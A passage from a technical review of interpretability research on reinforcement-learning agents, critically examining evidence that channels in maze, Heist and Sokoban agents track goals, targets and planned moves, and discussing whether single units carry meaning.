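The author then zeroed channel 121 in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes, up from 40 percent. Zeroing the channel helped in 15.7 percent of the mazes and hurt in 3.5 percent. Zero is a fair replacement value because the channel is often close to zero in normal play. The result is good evidence that the channel influences the agent's movements. A matching test with the cheese in the top left, where losing a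 push upwards should hurt, would help confirm the label.

Zeroing 16 of the layer's most relevant channels changed the action probabilities considerably in the one maze shown, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. Some of these channels never come near zero in normal play (channel 7, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55), so zeroing them is a poor test.

Trim and Grayston inspected the network's activations without changing them. In an early layer they found several channels that responded near the agent's own position, but none that singled out the cheese. They also grouped the positions in channel 55's layer by their activations across all 128 channels. The groups were hard to interpret, and one method put many positions in groups of their own. This neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that some channels track the cheese, because a response at the cheese's location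 affects only a few of the layer's 256 positions and may not form a visible group.

No independent team appears to have repeated the +5.5 test on this network. The closest experiment is in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026), where clamping one location in a channel also redirected a different maze agent, though mostly at values beyond the 99.9th percentile of its normal activations.

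## An agent with several goals that reuses the same channels

The maze agent had only one kind of object to collect, so its cheese-tracking channels might have represented cheese in particular or anything worth collecting. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent with four kinds of object to collect. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four kinds, at a different level for each, and the author found no separate channels for each kind.

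### Three keys and a gem

The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it must reach a gem. *EnvGen* (2024), which trains other agents on the same game, describes the gem as lying behind three colour-coded locks that open only in a fixed order. In the hardest levels, the agent therefore collects a blue key, a green key and a red key before the gem. The easiest levels have no keys.

The network has five convolutional layers, compared with the maze agent's 15, followed by dense layers. The design comes from *Understanding RL vision*, an article about an agent for the platform game CoinRun, and was chosen because it has fewer layers to analyse. The network was trained with PPO for about 800 million steps. This small network learned a successful policy only with an unlimited supply of new levels, not with the usual fixed set of 200 to 500. It then earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

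With the locks removed, the agent could take any object first, but it still took the blue key first in about 93 percent of trials. This habit gives the experiments a clear baseline, since any intervention that changes the agent's target has to overcome a strong preference.

### Swapping the object at the end of a corridor

To find out how the network distinguishes the objects, the author placed the agent at the foot of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step of a single run, the author recorded the network's activations for four versions of the image, which differed only in whether the object was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. The author then averaged each channel over all its positions to get one curve per object for each channel.

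The four curves rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a. In the conv4a channels that differed most between objects, the curves ran in parallel at different heights. The author concludes that the agent's target is encoded in how active a channel is, not in which channel is active.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose that a channel's average at step t, with object k in the maze, is

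m_k(t) = b(t) + c_k

where b(t) comes from the walls and the agent, which are the same in all four versions, and c_k is what the object adds. The correlation between any two curves is then exactly 1, whatever the values of c_k. A pure green-key detector, with c_k at 5 for the green key and 0 for everything else, would pass this test perfectly.

The heights of the curves are more informative. A green-key detector would produce one curve that stands apart and three that coincide, but in the channels with the largest differences, the curves for the objects were at separate levels. A dedicated detector should have been easiest to see in those channels, so this is good evidence that conv4a does not use one channel per object.

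It is less clear that the levels encode the agent's target. The objects differ in colour, and a channel that weights red, green and blue light differently will respond to each at a different level. An untrained network might do the same, and running the four versions of the image through one would show how much of the separation comes from training. The maze also contained only one object at a time, so the object in view was always the one to collect, and a response to the object would look identical to a response to the current target.

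### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the level of activation determines the target, then changing the level should change the target. The author tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each of the four arms, by adding the same number to every unit in every channel of a layer:

h′ = h + c

The table lists the strongest effects the author reports in two layers, and the unmodified agent for comparison.

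| Layer | Number added | Object collected first | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

The gem was the hardest object to steer the agent toward. Offsets in conv4a sent the agent there in at most 3 percent of trials, but offsets in the first layer, conv1a, did so in 50 percent. Large offsets made the agent more likely to collect nothing, though it usually still reached one of the objects.

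The clamp on the maze agent marked a place, whereas this intervention added the same number everywhere and so contained no information about where the green key was. The offset changed which object the agent preferred, but the later layers must still have located the key from the existing activations.

These figures are the best results from a range of offsets, so they are slightly inflated, but a switch from 93 percent blue to 94 percent green is far too large to result from that selection. The more serious weakness is that the author couldn't predict which offset would lead to which object. Raising the activations leads the agent to the green key in conv4a and to the red key in conv2a. Because the author could redirect the agent only by trying many values, the experiment shows that a layer's activation level matters, but not yet how that level encodes the target.

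### Regions that clear as the agent collects objects

The author based this explanation on watching the channels over whole episodes. In the channels that varied most, average activation jumped each time the agent collected something. In one episode, the average of channel 18 in conv4a rose from −12.6 at the start to −0.8 near the end. Maps of this channel showed that activation was strongly negative along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, activation around that object went to nearly zero.

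On this account, adding 4.8 to the layer makes an early stage of the game resemble a later one, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. In the episode above, that offset would have raised channel 18 from −12.6 to −7.8, which is between its starting and final levels. A larger offset should then lead to the red key, and a larger one still to the gem. In conv4a, however, the red key required a negative offset, which would have taken channel 18 to −18.4, well below its starting level. The author is unsure why a negative offset works and suggests that the signal may wrap around.

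Clamping gives stronger evidence for the regional signal. In the cross maze, the author set the activations in three of the four arms to zero. The image and the maze stayed the same, so the agent could still have entered any arm, but it went to the unclamped one in every trial. When the author shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent avoided the clamped regions whichever objects lay there. Zero is also a value the units take in normal play, unlike the values used in most of the other interventions on this agent.

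The summary describes the negative activations in two ways. They may mark places still worth visiting, or they may suppress objectives the agent should leave for later, with the suppression lifting when the agent collects an object. If they suppressed objectives, setting them to zero should have made the agent more likely to enter a region. The agent stayed away instead, which supports the first description.

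The interpretation "still worth visiting" may be too specific. Clamping a whole region to zero also removes any information the layer holds about the region's corridors and walls, and the agent may avoid the region because later layers receive nothing from it. A resampling test could separate these possibilities by replacing the region's activations with those from a run in which the agent had already emptied that arm. This would preserve the information about the corridor and remove only the sign of something to collect. Conversely, copying the negative pattern into an emptied arm should make the agent return there even though nothing is left to collect.

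How to interpret the clamp's effect also depends on what the network does with the layer's output. Many convolutional networks next replace negative values with zero. If this one does, a strongly negative activation affects later layers no differently than a zero, so the clamp can have worked only by removing positive activations in the same regions. Zeroing only the negative values, and then only the positive ones, would show which the agent uses.

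### Thirteen channels

The author next used backward elimination, dropping one channel at a time from the full 32, to look for the smallest set that could produce this avoidance. This left 13 channels. Clamping just these 13 to zero in a region kept the agent out of that region in every trial, whatever object it contained. Leaving out one more channel lowered the success rate by up to 25 percent.

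This shows that the 13 channels are sufficient for the effect, but the other 19 may also contribute to it. When two channels are redundant, backward elimination discards one and keeps the other, so dropping channels in a different order might have produced a different set.

The set alone also doesn't establish that its channels are shared between objects. If each object had three channels of its own, a set that worked for all four objects would need all 12. Dropping a channel that served only one object could then lower the success rate by as much as a quarter, which matches the largest drop observed. Reporting failures separately for each object would show whether removing a channel affects one object or all of them. Without that breakdown, the evidence for shared channels comes mainly from the matched recordings.

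### Object detectors in the first layer

Individual channels in conv1a seem to specialise. The author reports five channels with over 90 percent accuracy on blue keys, five on red keys and three on the gem. The network therefore has something like object-specific channels at its input, but the pattern has disappeared by conv4a, so whether the agent has such channels depends on the layer.

The first layer works directly on the image, and the objects have different colours, so a simple colour filter could detect keys very well. It would respond to a blue key whether or not the agent was heading for it. These channels are therefore more likely to represent what the agent sees than what it is pursuing. The accuracy figures could also be misleading. If "accuracy on blue keys" means the share of blue keys that a classifier labels correctly, a classifier that always answered "blue" would score 100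 percent.

The author also trained linear probes on entire layers, one to identify the current target and one to identify the direction to move in. Layers fc1 to fc3 are dense.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

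The author interprets this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the goal and the dense layers turn it into movement. The figures for the target fit this well, but those for the direction fit less well because accuracy is already 63.6 percent in conv3a and rises by less than four points by fc2.

The low accuracy for the target in conv1a is puzzling, because a linear probe on the whole layer can use every channel and should do at least as well as a probe on any single channel at the same task. The author suggests that the detectors are separate in conv1a and that the network does not combine them into a form a linear probe can read until conv2a. But separate detectors are the easiest case for a linear probe. It seems more likely that the single-channel tests used an easier task, such as detecting whether a blue key is present, or that the whole-layer probe was poorly trained.

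High accuracy in the middle layers doesn't prove that they represent a goal either. In normal play, the remaining objects determine the next target, which is always the blue key if there is one, so a probe can predict the target from a record of what is left. The 7 percent of trials in the maze without locks where the agent passed up the blue key would test this. If the probe still predicted "blue" in those trials, the layer would contain what the agent normally collects next rather than what it was pursuing at the time.

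### The autoencoder test

A channel that responds to four objects may be polysemantic, meaning that it mixes signals for unrelated things. To test this, the author trained sparse autoencoders on conv3a and conv4a. In its usual form, a sparse autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

and training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ · Σ f_i · |d_i|

Here h holds the channels' activations at one position, f the components and ĥ the rebuilt activations. The vector d_i is the i-th column of W_d, and λ sets how strongly training favours few active components. The author used four times as many components as channels, or 128 for a layer of 32 channels, and trained five autoencoders per layer. If the channels mixed separate object signals, some components should have represented single objects.

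None of the autoencoder components was specific to one object. Their activation levels differed between stages of the game in the same way as those of the original channels, and clamping a single component could redirect the agent to several different objects. The reconstructed activations explained nearly all of the variance, and the agent kept 99.6 percent of its performance with the autoencoder in conv4a and 102 percent with the one in conv3a. The author takes this as confirmation that the shared channels are not polysemantic.

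That conclusion is too strong. Near-perfect reconstruction is possible without finding any new structure, because

h_i = ReLU(h_i) − ReLU(−h_i)

An autoencoder can therefore copy 32 channels exactly with 64 components, using one for the positive part of each channel and one for the negative part, which leaves another 64 unused. If λ was low, training put little pressure on the autoencoder to do anything else, and the components would behave like the channels because they were copies of them. Comparing the number of components active at a time with the number of channels would indicate whether this happened.

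Even a well-trained autoencoder might not have separated the objects. If all four push the activations in the same direction by different amounts, one component of varying strength is enough to reconstruct them. The author's account predicts this, so the result is compatible with it, but mere copying would produce the same thing. Because each autoencoder processes only one position at a time, it also can't find a signal that the network spreads across positions, while a probe on the whole layer can.

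Results from other agents differ. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that autoencoder components matched an agent's actions slightly worse than single channels did, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) 5.9 percent lower on average. It suggests this is because each channel already had one meaning. The same lack of new components was therefore taken as evidence for specialised channels in one agent and for shared channels in another. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where an agent had to infer from feedback which bucket each shape belonged in, the components matched task concepts and specific actions. *Understanding RL vision*, whose network design the Heist agent follows, used a different method to combine channels and found detectors for objects in CoinRun. A network of this kind can evidently have object-specific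 directions that are not single channels.

Whether the Heist channels are polysemantic depends partly on what they signal. If they signal places worth visiting, a channel that responds to all three keys and the gem has a single meaning, because all four are such places. The clamping experiments give this reading some support, and the autoencoders add little more.

### Clamping single positions

The only tests of individual units in this agent patch a single position of one channel. The author used a forked maze with an object at the end of each arm, held one position of a conv4a channel at a chosen value, and recorded which object the agent went to. Many channels could redirect the agent to several objects, with different ranges of values for different objects. The author thinks this reinforces the idea that the level of activation specifies the object.

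A simpler explanation is that a high value marks its position as worth visiting, whatever object lies there. An object the agent is normally unlikely to take first would need a higher value than one it almost takes first, so each object would have its own range of effective values even if the values didn't encode its identity. Shuffling the objects among the arms and repeating the patches would help distinguish the two explanations. If the value specifies the object, the agent should follow that object to its new arm, even when the clamped position is unchanged.

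Most of the successful patches also needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The author accepts that these patches show what the learned weights can do, not how the network normally operates, and trusts the results of clamping regions to zero more. The best causal evidence is therefore about regions spanning many channels, not a single unit working within its normal range.

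### One game and one checkpoint

The author suggests that agents with one goal may develop dedicated channels while agents with several reuse theirs. But the Heist agent also had a third as many convolutional layers as the maze agent, played a different game and trained on an unlimited supply of levels, and any of these could explain the difference. It is also possible that the two agents don't differ in this way. Cheese was the only thing the maze agent could collect, so a channel for "something to collect here" would have looked exactly like a cheese channel. Training the maze agent's full-size network on Heist would be a more direct comparison, and the author notes that this network can learn the game.

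It's also uncertain how far the steering methods extend to other agents. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes attempts to change the goals of an agent for the survival game Craftax through its internal representations, with little success. That agent was a transformer, which has no channels laid out as maps of the screen, so there were no regions to clear.

Most of the Heist results come from one of the 60 checkpoints saved during training. The pattern of negative regions that clear as the agent collects objects appeared at other checkpoints too, but the roles of particular channels drifted. A label such as "channel 18 marks the places still to visit" therefore describes the network at one point in training, and an engineer using it to monitor the agent would have to check it again after any further training.

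## Channels that store planned moves in a Sokoban agent

The channels in the maze and Heist agents track things already on the screen, but a channel can also track a future move, such as a push the agent will make 30 steps later. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found such channels in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They also checked their labels against the weights that connect the channels, which few studies of agents have done. A later version appeared in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

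### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a bad push can trap a box in a corner and make the level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes in an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

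The network has three convolutional recurrent layers with 32 channels each, 96 in total. Each channel is a 10 × 10 grid with one position for each square of the playing area and its outer wall. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers in order three times and carries the resulting activations over to the next move. It has 1.29 million weights and trained for 2 billion steps.

Neither the architecture nor the training gives the agent an explicit model of the game to plan with, but extra time to process the first image still helps it. It solves 76.6 percent of medium-difficulty levels normally and 81.3 percent when it gets six extra steps before moving. The activations it carries from one step to the next therefore seem to accumulate useful information.

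### What a path channel records

Taufeeque and colleagues call a channel a path channel if a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in the channel's direction. Suppose a box stands in row 2, column 2 of a room, with its target in row 4, column 4. The agent will push the box down twice, then right twice. The table marks the squares where the box-down and box-right channels are high.

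| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | | |
| Row 2 | | Down (box here) | | |
| Row 3 | | Down | | |
| Row 4 | | Right | Right | (target) |

Following the directions from the box gives the plan. Neither channel is high at the target, because the box stays there.

Other channels store the agent's own route in the same way. If the agent starts just above the box, it has to walk around to the box's left side before it can push right, so the four pushes take six moves: down, down, left, down, right, right. The agent-down channel is high in row 1, column 2; row 2, column 2; and row 3, column 1. The first two are the box-down squares shifted up by one. In the trained network, the weights between a box-down channel and an agent-down channel make this shift.

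Some channels signal a move with a strongly negative activation, and many maps are offset from the board by a square or two. Taufeeque and colleagues corrected these offsets before labelling the maps.

One channel per direction would not be enough if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. The network has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box must cross a square sideways before a second box is pushed down from it, the long-term box-down channel is active at that square well in advance. The signal moves to the short-term channels once the first box has passed.

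Taufeeque and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the channels predict moves. The AUC is the probability that a square where the predicted move will happen has a higher activation than a square where it won't. Together, the channels scored above 0.95 for box movements up to 50 steps ahead.

The scores for distant moves are better evidence of stored plans than the scores for the next push. The next push can only start from a square with a box on it, so a channel that only marked the four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid would score about 0.98. It would do much worse at predicting pushes from squares that a box has yet to reach.

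### Labels for all 96 channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by eye and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | What a high activation indicates | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | A box will be pushed from this square in one direction | 20 |
| Agent-movement | The agent will move from this square in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
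| Grid next action | The agent's next move, marked at its own square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The agent's next move, marked across the whole grid | 4 |
| Entity | A target, and in some channels a box or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The next-action groups have one channel for each direction, and the output layers read the agent's move from the pooled channels.

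The researchers checked the labels with a linear regression that predicted each channel's activation from the present board and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.66, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the present board. These channels therefore track more than current positions. Correlations for individual box-movement channels ranged from 0.36 to 0.86, so this kind of label fits some of them much better than others.

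The combined-path group is the least convincing. Its average correlation was 0.48, not far above the 0.40 for unlabelled channels. One of its channels responds mainly to targets, and the description of another begins with the word "unclear". The unlabelled channels also seem to carry some information about future moves, since their correlation was only 0.16 without that information.

The paper describes the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful in a table, but suggests in the main text that some matter in difficult levels. Ablating these channels separately on easy and hard levels would help resolve this conflict.

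### Erasing the stored plan

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their contents should hurt the agent more than erasing those of other channels. But setting them to zero would be a poor test, because a channel's activation also reflects what the network has just computed from the current image. The agent might then fail because it lacked information about the walls and boxes, or because later layers received unusual values. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state (the activations that each layer passes on) with its average, the agent solved no levels, but this result doesn't show which channels hold the plan.

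They therefore ran the network on the previous image with an empty memory and inserted the resulting activations into the chosen channels. These activations contain what the network can work out from one image in one step, but nothing it built up earlier. The table shows how much this lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels.

| Channels with their memory erased | Number | Fall in solve rate |
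|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

Erasing the memory of the 37 randomly selected path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing that of the other 37 channels, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. The random selection made up 63 percent of the path channels, and erasing their memory caused 72 percent of the damage from erasing that of all path channels, so the remaining 22 could not make up for the loss.

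The test probably understates how much the agent depends on its stored plan. The recomputed activations already contain the start of a plan, which could be enough for a path as short as the one in the example. But the test does not check what any channel means. The agent's performance would drop in the same way if all the direction labels were wrong and the 59 channels encoded the plan differently.

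### Writing in a different move

Changing the agent's plan tests the labels more specifically. On 10,000 steps of play, Taufeeque and colleagues edited groups of channels to make the agent take an action other than the one it was about to take. They counted a step as a success if they could produce any alternative action. For comparison, they cite results from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, which edited the same network along directions found by linear probes.

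| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Probe directions for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe directions for agent movement | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are the least surprising, because the output layers compute the move directly from the pooled channels. The score for the box-movement channels is more informative, because an edit to them affects the agent's move only after several further stages.

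Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the low score for agent-movement channels to the steps used for testing. These channels affect the agent's move only when it isn't pushing a box, and many of the 10,000 test steps were pushes, when the box-movement channels determine where the agent goes. Scoring pushes separately from other steps would test this explanation.

The channels convincingly outperform the probes only for agent movement, where the gap is over 30 points. For box movement, the margins of error are 2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe, so their ranges overlap. The comparison is also less clear because the probe scores come from a set of harder levels.

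Counting any alternative action as a success also raises the scores. For the box-movement probe, the average over individual directions was 49.3 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for the best case. Using the best case is reasonable because some directions would push a box into a position it can't leave, and the agent tends to avoid such pushes even after the edit. However, this means that 86.3 percent is not the chance of producing a particular move.

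The test also covers only the agent's next action, but the distinctive claim about path channels is that they store later actions. A box-movement channel that affected only the immediate push could pass the test.

### Steering whole routes in another agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether stored plans affect longer stretches of play. They trained a separate agent with the same design and used linear probes instead of labelling channels. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave a square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. Each probe could also predict that the move would never happen.

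Each probe used only the 32 activations at one position of a layer. Giving it the surrounding 3 × 3 patch barely improved its predictions, so the layer stores information about a square mostly at the matching position. The convolutional architecture makes this alignment easy to learn.

Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. To make it take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from random probes.

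| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every layer, but the random probes also succeeded surprisingly often. The random probes' results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points for the agent's route, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent in many levels. Evidently, blocking a short route doesn't always require the right signal. The best evidence is from the third layer, where pushing the box along the long route succeeded 80.6 percent of the time with trained probes and hardly ever with random ones.

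The high scores for the agent's route support Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation for their low agent-movement score. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to choose a route before it reached any box, which is when agent-movement signals should matter most. However, Taufeeque and colleagues counted changes to a single action in ordinary levels, while Bush and colleagues counted whole solutions in levels designed to offer two routes.

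Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" signal at every step, so they did not show that the agent will carry out a plan inserted once. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found that the agent usually returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped inserting a poor one. This is expected if the network keeps recomputing its plan, but it limits how far ahead a single edit can affect the agent's behavior.

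Bush and colleagues' probes combine all 32 channels at a position, so their results don't show whether any one channel has a clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that such probes work by collecting information from the path channels. In earlier work on their network, single channels predicted the agent's next action about as well as linear probes on all channels, which supports this argument for the next action.

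### Checking labels against the weights

The tests so far used activations and behaviour in a sample of levels. The weights between channels are the same in every level, so they provide a different kind of evidence. If a channel stores downward pushes, its weights should reflect how a box moves when pushed down.

In simplified form, leaving out the recurrent layers' gates, Taufeeque and colleagues' account of a box-down channel amounts to

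D′(r, c) = a·D(r − 1, c) + b·D(r + 1, c) + t·R(r, c − 1) − w·R(r, c) + s(r, c)

where D and R are the activations of the box-down and box-right channels at row r and column c, D′ is the updated value, and a, b, t and w are positive weights. The terms work as follows:

- The weight a extends a path forward. A box pushed down from the square above arrives here and can continue down.
- The weight b extends a path backward. A box that will be pushed down from the square below has to get there first, perhaps from here.
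- The weight t adds turns, since a box that arrives from the left can then go down. It is smaller than a and b, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.
- The weight w makes the directions compete, because a box can't leave a square in two directions at once.
- The term s comes from the board. It starts paths at boxes and targets, and its negative values stop them at walls and targets.

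In the example, one path grows down from the box while another grows backward from the target, moving left along row 4. They meet in row 4, column 2, where the box has to turn. Each update extends a path by one square, so repeating the layers lets paths grow several squares between moves.

The same weights also remove bad paths. If a path runs into a wall, the activation at its end becomes negative, and the extension weights spread this negative value back along the path until the path disappears.

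This evidence is independent because Taufeeque and colleagues chose the labels by watching activations, and the weights might not have matched them. A channel might correlate with downward pushes for many reasons, but there would be little reason for its weights to shift activity one square down and one square up unless it represented movement along that line. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity can be a poor guide to importance, but that is less of a concern here because the weights show how the network uses the channel's signal.

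However, the clear pattern is an average over many pairs of channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the weights between individual box-down channels, most did not show it. The weights are therefore stronger evidence for the labels of the group than for the label of any one channel.

The researchers also tested the account by changing weights. In a level with two equally good paths, one going down first and the other right first, the network normally drops one within a few steps. When they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both paths stayed active, as the competition term predicts.

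In another test, the network started with two partly finished paths stored in its channels. One had 13 squares and the other 7, and each stopped two squares short of the target. The network kept the longer path, but when that path instead stopped three squares short, the network kept the shorter one. This fits an account in which the network keeps whichever path first connects with a strong activation, regardless of length. The agent usually takes short routes because short paths normally connect sooner.

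### Other training runs and larger levels

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more agents with the same design but different random starting weights. This time they labelled channels automatically, selecting those whose AUC for some future movement exceeded 0.95. They found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent movement in each new agent, and 38 in the original. Every agent had both short-term and long-term channels and similar weights for extending paths, and most had weights that made directions compete.

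The automatic labels only roughly match the manual ones, with an F1 score of 73.7 percent for box and agent movement in the original agent. The result is good evidence that this design repeatedly learns path channels when trained on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't extend to other architectures or games.

Larger levels also tested whether the recurrent weights extend the paths. The agent trained only on 10 × 10 grids, and it fails on a 40 × 40 level because the activations fade as a path grows, usually after 10 to 15 squares. If the recurrent weights extend the paths, strengthening them should let the agent plan longer ones. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the agent's output layers, which accept only 10 × 10 grids, with a small probe. When they multiplied the recurrent weights by a constant, the agent solved the level.

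The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but an appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. The difference matters because its effect compounds from square to square. For example, if an activation keeps 80 percent of its strength from one square to the next, 4 percent is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96 percent per square, which leaves 54 percent after the same distance. With 1.4, the activation would grow by 12 percent per square, so even weak or mistaken paths could spread.

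This success supports the idea that fading paths caused the failure, but it is weaker evidence about the path channels. The change strengthened all the recurrent weights, and strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well. Other channels may help extend the paths, or the path channels may need the input from other channels to grow along with their own.

### Tests on single channels

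Most of these tests act on groups of channels. The memory test erased at least 37 channels at a time, the interventions edited all channels with a given kind of label, and Bush and colleagues' vectors changed all 32 channels at a position. Mini and colleagues, by contrast, could redirect their maze agent by clamping one activation. The six box-down channels in the Sokoban agent might be nearly identical, or they might have different functions despite sharing a label.

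The closest test of an individual channel examined how the network drops a path blocked by a wall. In one example, a box-right channel had a negative activation at the wall square. When Taufeeque and colleagues made this value positive, the path stayed active as though the wall were not there. Across many such cases, 85.1 percent of these changes in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term channels kept the neighbouring square's activation from falling. They suggest that the rate is lower for short-term channels because negative values there also serve other purposes, such as suppressing competing directions.

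The researchers' notes on individual channels describe two ablations. Removing one combined-path channel made solutions slightly longer in some levels. Removing an entity channel, which marks targets and boxes, changed the agent's play in 18 of 20 levels. The larger effect therefore came from a channel that mainly represents the board, although the changed solutions were not necessarily worse.

To test a single path channel directly, researchers could raise the activation of one box-down channel at a square several moves ahead of a box and leave the other five box-down channels unchanged. If the box later moved down from that square more often than after the same change to an unlabelled channel, the label would hold for that channel as well as for its group.

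## Arguments for and against reading single units

Taufeeque and colleagues had better evidence for the labels of groups of channels than for the label of any one channel. There are general reasons to expect this result, because there are several arguments for doubting that a single unit is the right place to look for meaning. Most come from work on image classifiers, and how strong they are depends on the kind of layer.

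### The choice of axes

Suppose that one unit in a linear layer holds the agent's position to the east, x, and another its position to the north, y. A second network could hold the same information in different coordinates:

u = (x + y) / √2

v = (y − x) / √2

These two units measure position along the diagonals. If h is the vector of activations in the first network, R the rotation that turns it into the second, and W the matrix of outgoing weights, then

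(W·Rᵀ)·(R·h) = W·h

because Rᵀ undoes R. The next layer receives the same input in both networks, so they behave identically in every situation. Yet one has a "north unit" and the other doesn't. Ablation can't settle which description is right, because silencing a unit removes north–south information in one network and diagonal information in the other. On this argument, the tuning of a single unit reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

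Rotating a hidden layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights preserves the output only if no function acts on each unit separately in between. Most hidden layers apply such a function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector 45 degrees clockwise first gives (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and the next layer can't recover what was lost. Swapping two units along with their weights, or doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights, still preserves a ReLU network's output, but neither change mixes units. The unit axes are therefore special to such a network, although this doesn't guarantee that people will find them meaningful.

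Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, compared silencing single units with silencing random directions in image classifiers, where their "units" are whole channels. To silence a random direction, they rotated the channels of a late layer at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. Silencing a channel reduced accuracy on the worst-affected image class more than silencing a random direction did, though the difference in overall accuracy was small.

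Random directions are a weak baseline, however. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) propose a stricter comparison between units selective for a feature and mixed directions selective for the same feature. If silencing the mixed directions reduces performance more, the network relies more on the distributed code. The nearest equivalent in agents is Taufeeque and colleagues' comparison of path channels with linear probes, in which the channels did clearly better only for the agent's own movements.

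*Understanding RL vision* used non-negative matrix factorization to look for directions in a CoinRun agent that stood for objects such as coins and buzzsaws. The method could mix channels, but most of the directions it found were close to single channels. This is weaker evidence for reading single units than it seems, because the method can only add channels together, and most rotations also require subtracting them. A method that treats all directions alike would be a fairer test.

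The argument from rotation applies most directly to Banino and colleagues' grid-like units, because their layer is linear. Only dropout treats its units separately. In its usual form, dropout at a rate of one half multiplies each activation by either 0 or 2 at random, which leaves the average unchanged. If training minimises squared error, this noise adds

Σ h_i² · |w_i|²

to the average loss, where h_i is the activation of unit i and w_i the vector of its outgoing weights. Rotation changes this sum. If one unit carries a signal of 1 with a weight of 1, the added loss is 1. If a rotation splits the signal evenly between two units, each has an activation of 0.71 and a weight of 0.71, and the added loss is 0.5. Banino and colleagues used a different loss, but there too the noise acts on individual units.

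Dropout therefore gives the linear layer preferred axes, but it also encourages the network to spread a signal across several of them. Zhou and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a classifier with dropout on half of the channels in its last convolutional layer. Silencing any one channel then did much less damage to its worst-affected class, and far fewer channels matched a recognisable visual concept. The axes along which the grid-like units appear are therefore not arbitrary, but dropout also makes any one of these units less likely to carry a distinct meaning.

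Some of Banino and colleagues' experiments don't depend on how the network's activity is divided into units. Replacing the whole goal code would have the same effect in any rotated version of the network, but silencing the 64 most grid-like units would have a different effect, because the units in a rotated network would have different spatial maps.

### Superposition

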